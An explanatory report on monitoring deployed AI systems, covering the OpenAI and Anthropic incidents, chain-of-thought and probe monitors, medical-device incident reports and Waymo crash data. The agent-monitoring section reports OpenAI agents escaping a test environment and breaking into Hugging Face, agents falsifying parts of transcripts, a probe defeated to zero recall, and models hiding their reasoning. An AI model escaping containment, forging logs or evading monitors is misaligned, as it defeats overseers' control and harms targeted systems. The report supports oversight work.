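User approval was a poor measure of sycophancy because people often like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The company was therefore relying partly on user approval in both training and testing. A monitor that tracked only thumbs-up ratings might well have recorded an improvement.

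On 2 May OpenAI announced that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, try some versions on volunteers first and announce even subtle updates.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's case took much longer to resolve. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first of three faults began on 5 August 2025, when about 0.8% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind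 of server. Some had many more, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, and sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the compiler fault until Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

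Before releasing changes, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and gave new versions to a small group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users exposed the faults through complaints that began in early August, but these looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open its investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's server change. Its privacy rules also slowed the work because engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

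Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and had rolled out the fix to its own service and Google's cloud by 16 September. It removed the character fault on 2 September, and the compiler fault from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September.

A small fault of this kind is hard to see in the overall rate of bad answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a judge finds 5% of normal answers bad, and 20% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises only to 5.12%. If the company judges 10,000 answers a day, chance typically moves the rate by about 0.2 points, which hides the rise. But about 80 of those answers come from the wrong servers, and about 16 of the 80 are bad, instead of the four expected at the normal rate. A company that logs which server handled each request and compares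 the servers could notice this within a day.

Anthropic promised several fixes, including evaluations that can better distinguish a working system from a broken one and tools to investigate feedback without sacrificing privacy. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, as the invented hospital does with its 200 records.

### More faults in 2026

User complaints again led Anthropic to faults in Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

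| Change | Time in effect | What tests had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced how long the model thought by default | 34 days (4 March to 7 April) | Slightly worse results on most tasks, but much faster |
| Cleared old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it on every turn | 15 days (26 March to 10 April) | No fault found by code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| Told the model to keep its text short | 4 days (16 to 20 April) | No loss in several weeks of internal testing |

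The bug made Claude forget why it had taken earlier steps, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. A nightly set of single questions would have missed it. The instruction to write less was easier to test for. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, so broader testing before release could probably have caught the problem.

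Anthropic had promised better evaluations seven months earlier, but users still found these faults first. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2025 faults were in the systems that run the model and the 2026 faults were in a product built on top of it. In 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that the underlying service was unaffected. Still, Claude Code users get the whole product, so monitoring only the model leaves part of it unchecked.

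The company has since said that more of its staff will use the same version as the public, and that it will run broad tests for every change to the system prompt and introduce risky changes gradually. In a statement reported by Fortune (2026), it rejected criticism that it had not been open with users.

Both companies wrote their own accounts and chose what to include, but the accounts are unflattering and give specific dates, which makes them more believable than a general assurance that monitoring works. They can't show how often monitoring catches a fault early, because companies have less reason to publish a long explanation when few users noticed anything.

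### Monitoring an agent before it acts

A bad answer from a chatbot does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent can delete a file or send a payment by itself. Finding the mistake a week later may be too late, so developers use monitors that can stop an action before it happens. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI system reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes while planning them.

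False alarms build up over a long task. A monitor that stops one harmless action in 1,000 will interrupt about 18% of tasks with 200 actions. If staff have to review all the stopped actions, they may start approving them without looking. The operator can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then let more harmful actions through.

An agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, helps with monitoring because the same action can have different purposes. An agent that deletes a log may be freeing up storage or hiding a mistake, and its reasoning may show which. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI, found that monitors that read the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only actions. It also found that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor, and concluded that leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

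*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, likewise recommends the method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Part of the difficulty is that training can change what the model writes. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that supervising a model's reasoning during training might make the model safer but its reasoning less useful to a monitor. It warns that technical and commercial pressures could leave monitors unable to see a model's reasoning.

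In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company estimated that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the monitor was not running on those agents. OpenAI was judging its own tool with hindsight, so the estimate may be generous. The main model was a research model not intended for release, but a deployed agent could also go unwatched if nobody checks that its monitor is on.

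The records of that incident were also less reliable than ordinary logs. Henry reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the log on a system that the agent has no permission to change.

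### What makes agents harder to monitor

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers understand their limits poorly. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how the most useful ones might degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. These results come from the institute's tests of leading models before release, so they are a reason for concern about monitoring systems in use, but they don't measure how well it works.

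Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can work out a harmful plan without writing any of it down, a monitor that reads the text can rely only on the model's actions. AI systems may also behave differently when observed.

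For this reason, developers are trying to monitor a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies this activity, once aimed mainly to explain fully how its models work, but Lindsey reports that it now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier than explaining the models fully, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that do this. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

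Simpler tools called probes look for signs of one concept in a model's internal activity. Henry, who builds probes, cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's recall to zero, meaning it caught none of the cases it was meant to detect. The experimenters had access to the probe or control over the model's training, which an agent in ordinary use would not normally have. Probes could still be useful alongside other monitors, especially if the other monitors fail on different cases.

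A hospital that rents a chatbot cannot access the model's internals, so it relies on the developer to use these tools. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how well the company oversees agents working on its own systems. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check such figures.

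## What incident reports can and cannot show

Users of Claude found several faults that Anthropic's tests had missed. Users of other AI systems can do the same if they notice a fault and report it to someone who keeps a record. Researchers and journalists often count these records to judge how safe a system is, but the count also depends heavily on whether people notice and report the faults.

### From a harm to a report

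At the invented hospital, 20 patients a month deteriorate without an alert. A nurse can report one of these cases only after noticing that no alert came. Suppose this happens in ten cases. In five of those, the nurse suspects the model rather than another cause, such as a late laboratory result. About half of these nurses know where to report the problem, and four in five of those take the time. The hospital therefore receives about two reports a month for 20 failures, even though no single step loses more than half the cases.

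Even people who work in safety often can't tell whether an AI system has made a mistake. ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates patient safety problems, surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. ECRI also warned, in a release covered by the trade magazine 24x7, that a culture of blame can discourage staff from reporting what they do notice.

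Some failures give nobody a reason to report. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) imagine a triage tool that doctors ignore because they find it useless. Doctors don't usually think of a useless tool as something to report, so the regulator never hears about it.

### How a falling count can hide a rising failure rate

The number of reports is the product of three things:

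*reports = exposure × failure rate × chance that someone reports a failure*

Exposure is how much people use the system, measured in patients, miles or conversations. The table applies the formula to a year at the invented hospital.

| Situation | Patients | Missed deteriorations per 1,000 patients | Chance of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24,000 | 10 | 10% | 24 |
| Recall falls to 70%, and staff get out of the habit of reporting | 24,000 | 15 | 5% | 18 |
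| Recall falls to 70%, and the model runs on half as many patients | 12,000 | 15 | 10% | 18 |
| Recall stays at 80%, and the hospital encourages reporting | 24,000 | 10 | 20% | 48 |

In the second and third rows, reports fall by a quarter while the failure rate rises by half. In the last row, reports double although the model is as good as before. A manager who judged the model by its reports would worry only about the last row.

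The hospital knows how many patients the model runs on, but it can work out the chance that a failure gets reported only by counting failures another way, such as by checking patients' records. It can then estimate the failure rate from that count without the reports.

### Reports on medical devices

The FDA receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. Manufacturers must report such events, but doctors and patients can choose whether to. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to estimate rates, follow trends or compare devices. Many events go unreported, there may be no verification that the device was at fault, and the database has no figures on how often people use each device.

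Babic and colleagues studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. (According to the paper's text, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%, but based on its table, no four devices could account for more than 82%.) These two products may not be worse than the others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

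The details were often missing or misleading. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Two reports recorded a death, but the person reporting each one had indicated that the device was not to blame.

The form also has no place for faults that appear only across many patients, such as poor calibration. If a model estimates a patient's risk of a disease at 80% and the patient turns out to be healthy, that one case doesn't show that the model was wrong.

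*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, describes a large rise in reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about the system in about its first three years on the market. After its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 in about four years, including reports of at least ten injuries. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The system's current owner told Reuters that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

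The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold. A fault in the new software, more operations, or a greater willingness to report could each explain the rise, and it's impossible to tell which from the reports alone. Knowing the number of operations each year would help. If operations also grew ninefold, that would account for the whole rise, but if they held steady, more operations could not be the cause.

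It is also difficult to find the reports that concern AI. Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in the FDA's list of AI products, but could identify only some, at least 115, that mentioned software, algorithms or programming. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the standard naming system for medical devices has no codes for AI, so its researchers had to screen reports by hand.

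A device with no reports may still be faulty. Ren, Zheng and colleagues followed 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024 (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in the FDA's database and no safety notice in 18 European countries. Some manufacturers may have found the fault themselves, and the search may have missed some reports because it relied on device names.

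The FDA is moving its device reports into a new system that also covers drugs, food and other products. It expects the reports to be quicker to publish and easier to search, but its announcement does not mention adding figures on how much the devices are used.

In August 2026 ECRI extended its reporting network, which has collected reports of problems with medical technology since 1972, to cover AI errors explicitly. The network accepts near misses and wrong outputs that staff caught in time, many of which would not meet the FDA's definition of a reportable malfunction. ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with the person who sent it, which gives staff more reason to report. The network should therefore raise the chance that someone reports a failure, so a rise in its count of AI errors over the next year would be weak evidence that AI in hospitals is getting worse.

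### Incidents that reach the news

The best-known public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news stories, so whether an incident is recorded depends largely on whether a journalist finds it interesting. A driverless car that blocks an ambulance will probably make the news, but a discharge summary that omits an allergy probably won't. Someone refused a loan may never learn that AI played a part. Journalists' interests also change, so a common fault could stop being reported because it is no longer new.

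*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that governments run reporting systems for AI like those for medicines and vaccines, and calls this a critical first step towards judging the costs and benefits of regulation. *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, argues that governments should combine incident reports with data on where and how people use AI. The usage data would show how much use the reports should be measured against. Fifty reports of dangerous medical advice would suggest a much higher rate if a chatbot had answered ten million medical questions than if it had answered a billion.

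### Crash reports for automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, requires the operators of automated cars to report even minor crashes. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has to file a report if one of its cars scratches another vehicle. Human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, an estimated 60% or more of crashes that damage only property, and 32% of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police. Comparing raw counts would therefore make automated cars look worse than they are.

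In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), tried to correct for this difference. They read operators' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and used a common-sense standard to judge which ones people would normally report to the police. Only 22% qualified, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026).

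The number of filings also differs from the number of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 filings on automated driving systems (ADS) to 2,450 incidents. Some filings were older versions or duplicates, and others concerned car parks or cars whose automation was off.

Even a seemingly objective fact, such as whether a vehicle was towed, can mislead. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Jang explains that operators recover any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. If a researcher counts every crash with a tow as serious, reversing accidents make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. If the researcher ignores tows of automated cars, none of those reversing accidents counts as serious.

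### Compliance data misread as a comparison

Lin and colleagues argue that people often treat data collected for monitoring or legal compliance as if it were designed to compare systems. They describe four ways such data can fail to match the claims people base on it.

The events that companies report don't always measure the quality people want to judge. For years, California required companies testing automated cars to report the miles they drove and their disengagements, in which the test driver took over or the system handed back control. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats the increase in miles between Waymo's disengagements as an increase in reliability, and converts it into an estimated crash rate. But a company can also increase the miles between disengagements by telling its drivers to intervene less or by testing on easier roads. California's motor vehicle department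 describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies. The state has since adopted broader reporting rules.

An exposure mismatch occurs when someone compares counts without accounting for how much each system was used. A company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with ten crashes in a million miles. A domain mismatch occurs when a claim extends to conditions the data don't cover, as when someone uses a good record on dry city streets to predict safety in snow.

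The last mismatch Lin and colleagues describe concerns capture and governance, meaning who decides what to record and who can see it. In Jang's example, when a Waymo car has no driver, Waymo enters "none" in the driver-type field, but Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" to find driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 gets 456, of which 455 are Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576.

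Operators also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions, instructing it to ignore fault. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. A study that relies on these descriptions could therefore make automated cars look safer than they are.

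### Waymo's crash rate

Crashes per mile are a much better measure than raw counts. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates the rate for human drivers at 3.77. By these figures, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

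Waymo compares crashes from its own reports to NHTSA with human crashes from police records in the areas where it operates. It excludes human driving on freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These steps account for much of the difference in where Waymo's cars and human drivers drive.

Waymo raises the crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The unreported share may differ between cities, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily calculate the uncertainty. But its comparison of crashes in which an airbag inflated also shows a reduction of 82%, without any such adjustment.

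Waymo has an interest in the result, though it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes so that others can repeat the analysis. The IIHS study provides a partly independent check for 2021 to 2024. It found 64 police-reportable crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, as Collision Repair Mag reports. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

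The IIHS team depended on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. If the team had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes because of how Waymo described them, the true rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate.

Results for single cities are less certain. In San Francisco, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable may explain the low IIHS figure. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 4% higher than human drivers', but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two such crashes over that distance, at their average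 rate for the four cities studied.

Insurance claims offer a check that does not use crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. However, these were liability claims, so they mostly reflect crashes for which someone blamed Waymo.

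Part of Waymo's advantage comes from empty cars rather than better driving. A human-driven car always has someone in it, but Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, which has no occupants to injure. In one of Jang's comparisons, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes involving human-driven cars. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Fewer injuries are good whatever the reason, but the 82% figure probably overstates how much better Waymo's cars are at avoiding dangerous crashes. Empty cars distort the IIHS figure of 68% less, because it includes crashes without injuries.

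Streetsblog USA also objects that the average human driver, whom both studies compare with Waymo, is too low a standard because that average includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. The insurance study did compare Waymo with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, and still found that Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

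Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver in the places where both drive. They don't show the same for automated cars in general, because no other company had published enough mileage for IIHS to calculate a rate.

A cumulative comparison is also a poor way to monitor for changes. Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. At their usual rate, that means about 11 injury crashes a month. If a software update raised the rate by half, the next month would bring about 17 crashes, but the cumulative reduction would still round to 82%. Somebody has to examine each month or software version separately to notice the change. This will get harder for the federal system as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading and coding each description unsustainable,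 and according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026), they judged federal monitoring inadequate for a large expansion of automated driving.

### What a single report can reveal

To calculate a rate, someone must first decide what to count. A person who files an incident report can describe a fault that nobody had thought to count, so reports can reveal unanticipated faults even though most other cases go unreported.

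The WAVE Clinical Platform lets hospital staff follow patients' heart rates and alarms from a distance. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about it in the FDA's database, and both described emergency alerts that had failed to reach the intended staff. Neither patient was seriously harmed, but a repeat could have killed someone. The reports don't show whether the manufacturer was already checking that alerts arrived. A test of whether the platform measured heart rates correctly would have missed the fault, because the fault was in how alerts were delivered.

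The same fault could occur in the invented hospital, where the model might flag a patient correctly but send the alert to a phone that nobody carries. This would count as a success in the monthly recall figure, because the system logged an alert before the patient deteriorated. One nurse's report would be enough for the hospital to start recording whether each alert reached someone, and it could then measure how often alerts reach no one.

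The blood glucose monitor in the same database had 275 reports, many of them about users' own mistakes, such as using expired test strips. Anyone who ranked devices by number of reports would have investigated the glucose monitor long before the missing emergency alerts.

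## What happens after an alarm

An alarm helps patients only if somebody then corrects the fault. In the invented hospital, a fall in recall from 80% to 70% means that ten more patients a month deteriorate without an alert. This continues until staff repair the model or find another way to protect those patients. The delay has four parts:

*time to correction = detection + diagnosis + decision + repair*

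Detection ends when the alarm goes off, diagnosis when the cause is known, decision when someone with the authority to choose has chosen, and repair when a tested correction is in use. The detection time in the table, 1.4 months, is the average if the hospital labels every deterioration. The other times are invented.

| Stage | Months | Extra patients who deteriorate without an alert |
|---|---|---|
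| Detection | 1.4 | 14 |
| Diagnosis | 1.0 | 10 |
| Decision | 0.5 | 5 |
| Repair, including tests | 2.0 | 20 |
| Total | 4.9 | 49 |

If treatment prevents half of the deteriorations that follow an alert, about 25 of these 49 patients deteriorate needlessly. A better statistical test could shorten only the detection stage, which accounts for less than a third of the delay.

The hospital could spare more patients by temporarily lowering the score at which the model raises an alert. This might bring recall back to 80%, but it would also cause more false alerts. If the hospital did this within a week of the alarm, about 16 patients would be affected instead of 49, even if the full repair took just as long.

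### Who has to act

The table gives one way to divide the work at the invented hospital, with a typical way for each step to fail.

| Step | Who needs authority | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the signal | The monitoring team | Staff dismiss a real fault as chance |
| Find the cause | An investigator with access to the hospital's and the vendor's records | Each side has half the evidence and blames the other |
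| Limit use | A senior clinician on duty | Nobody on the night shift knows who may suspend the model |
| Repair or roll back | The vendor or the hospital's software team | Nobody kept the old version |
| Test the repair | Someone who did not make it | The test covers only the fault that set off the alarm |
| Inform those affected | The hospital's safety lead, and the vendor for its other customers | Other hospitals keep using the faulty version |
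| Resume or retire | The committee that approved the model | Nobody has set conditions for its return |

Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, urged hospitals in November 2026 to settle who has this authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the system at once, suspending it across a unit, and returning it to use. It also suggests drills to test the plan.

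An alarm needs to be confirmed because the measurement itself may have changed. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a drop in a system's clinical score in months 15 and 16 of monitoring and attributes it to a change in the radiologist who did the scoring. Repairing the software would not have addressed that cause.

An operator can limit use before it knows the cause or has a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road it could not cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By the end of that day, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated the maps in all affected cars, while the permanent remedy was still in development (NHTSA letter, 2026).

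But switching a system off is not always the safe choice. At 70% recall, the hospital's model still catches 70 deteriorations a month. Without the model, those 70 would also go without an alert, seven times as many as the fault adds. The hospital should suspend the model only if nurses have another way to find these patients, such as more frequent checks.

Rolling back to an earlier version is often the fastest repair. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day because it still had that version and knew which update had caused the problem. A rollback doesn't help when the fault comes from a change in the patients or the equipment, because the old version would run under the same new conditions.

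### Two studies from radiology

Few studies follow a deployed system from alarm to correction. One of the best accounts is from the Mayo Clinic, where Cook and colleagues investigated an algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and brain. It often crashed without producing output. Specialists then had to draw the outline from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44.

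The specialists filed reports, but each case looked different and nobody could see the pattern. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. The team didn't analyse the failures together until the algorithm's annual review. Most came from a new type of scanner, but not all scans from it failed. The large images and thin slices that the new scanners often produced caused the failures.

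The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres. A new model was in development for the new scanners. The restriction alone saved time, because the algorithm had often run for more than an hour on large images before crashing, longer than a specialist needed to do the job by hand. Finding the cause of the failures was the slow stage. Staff had noticed the failures long before the review, so a more sensitive alarm would have helped little, but a monthly analysis of the accumulated reports might have found the pattern sooner.

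Mayo also used temporary fixes. When a changed scan description stopped scans from automatically reaching its nerve-fibre algorithm, support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team repaired the routing. Mayo tells the person who reported a fault when it has been resolved.

Rohren and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial system made by Aidoc that flags bleeding in the brain, as Carey describes in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*. The team had 332,809 head scans from 37 American radiology practices, taken between December 2023 and May 2024, and the system had flagged 13,569 of them. A language model read the radiologists' reports so that the team could compare them with the flags. Radiologists then checked 200 flagged cases and found that the language model had misread one report.

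Aidoc and the radiologists' reports agreed in 60% of those cases. In about 36%, Aidoc had raised a false alarm. In 3.5%, it had found bleeding that the radiologist had missed, so roughly one disagreement in eleven was the radiologist's error. A monitor that counted every disagreement as Aidoc's error would have overstated its false alarms. Because only flagged cases were checked, they can't show how many bleeds Aidoc missed.

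The odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on GE scanners, though that ratio is imprecise because there were only 200 cases. At Mayo, scanner type turned out to be a proxy for image size and slice thickness. If something similar was true here, a practice that stopped using Aidoc on every Philips scanner would lose many good results along with the bad ones. El Arab and colleagues list the Mayo study, but not this one, among those that link monitoring to a correction. This study is good evidence that a practice can detect and narrow down a fault with few resources, but it leaves open whether anyone then fixes the fault.

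### A second reader for skin lesions

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) followed a system called DERM at two English hospital trusts, Birmingham and West Suffolk, from July 2021 to October 2022. DERM examines magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients with suspected cancer. If it judged all of a patient's lesions benign, it marked the patient for discharge. A consultant dermatologist then reviewed the case within 48 hours and could send the patient to a hospital dermatologist instead.

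The maker, Skin Analytics, replaced version A with version B in April 2022, aiming to clear more benign lesions without missing more cancers.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges the second reader overturned | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Cancers found among those patients | 12 | 0 |
| Lesions needing referral that DERM referred, Birmingham | 93.4% | 87.4% |
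| Lesions needing referral that DERM referred, West Suffolk | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| Benign lesions that DERM cleared, Birmingham | 49.4% | 73.4% |
| Benign lesions that DERM cleared, West Suffolk | 40.7% | 70.1% |

Version B marked no patients with cancer for discharge, compared with about 14 expected at version A's rate. That difference is far too large to be chance, although the patients may have differed between the two periods. But version B failed to refer about twice the share of lesions that needed referral. It referred all the confirmed cancers in its sample, so the lesions it missed were precancerous or suspicious. Testing the update only on cancers would not have shown this decline.

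A panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert looked for the cause of each missed cancer. Version A had labelled three rare cancers benign, and two of these were melanomas under the skin with no visible change on the surface. The panel decided that these two lesions had been unsuitable for the service, so selecting patients better would address such misses more directly than a new model would.

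The paper concludes that the second read is no longer needed for low-risk lesions. Skin Analytics funded the study and employed three of the authors, and the second readers worked with the company. Dropping the second read would remove the step that caught the 12 cancers. Reviewing a random tenth of discharges would take less work than reviewing them all, but it would be slower to reveal a problem. If a later version returned to version A's rate, a tenth of 1,783 discharges would contain one or two cancers on average, and none about a quarter of the time.

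### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 shows the whole process that follows an alarm, including a repair that did not last. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first incidents, and American Bazaar (2026) describes the company's response in April and May. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) cover the later events. A safety recall here is a manufacturer's formal notice of a defect, which it can often fix by updating software, and is unrelated to the accuracy measure called recall.

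| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix six times | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Began a review on 20 April, then restricted freeway driving in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered a work zone near San Francisco | Waymo | Stopped all freeway driving the next day, issued a safety recall in June and returned in July |
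| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Waymo | Updated the software on 6 November |
| Early November | Three cars entered closed lanes, and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November |
| After 11 November | The DMV's order | Waymo | Paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too |
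| 19 November | The autumn incidents | Waymo | Filed a safety recall for closed lanes |

Each signal was either an incident or an order issued after one. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so the fault could not have shown up in Waymo's crash rate.

Waymo's April restriction was too narrow. It limited freeway driving in Phoenix, but 29 days after the second set of incidents there, the company's cars entered a work zone in another state. In May the company limited use everywhere within a day, and it began updating the software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). By October its cars were entering closed lanes again. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV cited the failure of these earlier corrections when it explained its order. The June update may still have made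 incidents rarer, but outsiders can't tell without Waymo's freeway mileage before and after it.

Accounts differ on whether Waymo's cars entered closed lanes before or after its November software update. The DMV says three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, the day before the update. Waymo says in its recall notice that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days after the update, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) dates that incident to 9 November. If both accounts describe the same incident, it is evidence that the update failed only if the later date is correct.

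Waymo had responded to the autumn incidents by changing the software while its cars kept using freeways. The DMV could stop the freeway driving without first working out the cause of the incidents. Its power ends at the state line, but Waymo extended the pause to Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The public learned of the order on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes covers 4,488 cars. There is no permanent fix yet, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. Waymo filed a second recall the same day, after a collision in which one of its cars followed a police officer's directions and then had its view of the officer blocked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the repair for the second recall on 6 November.

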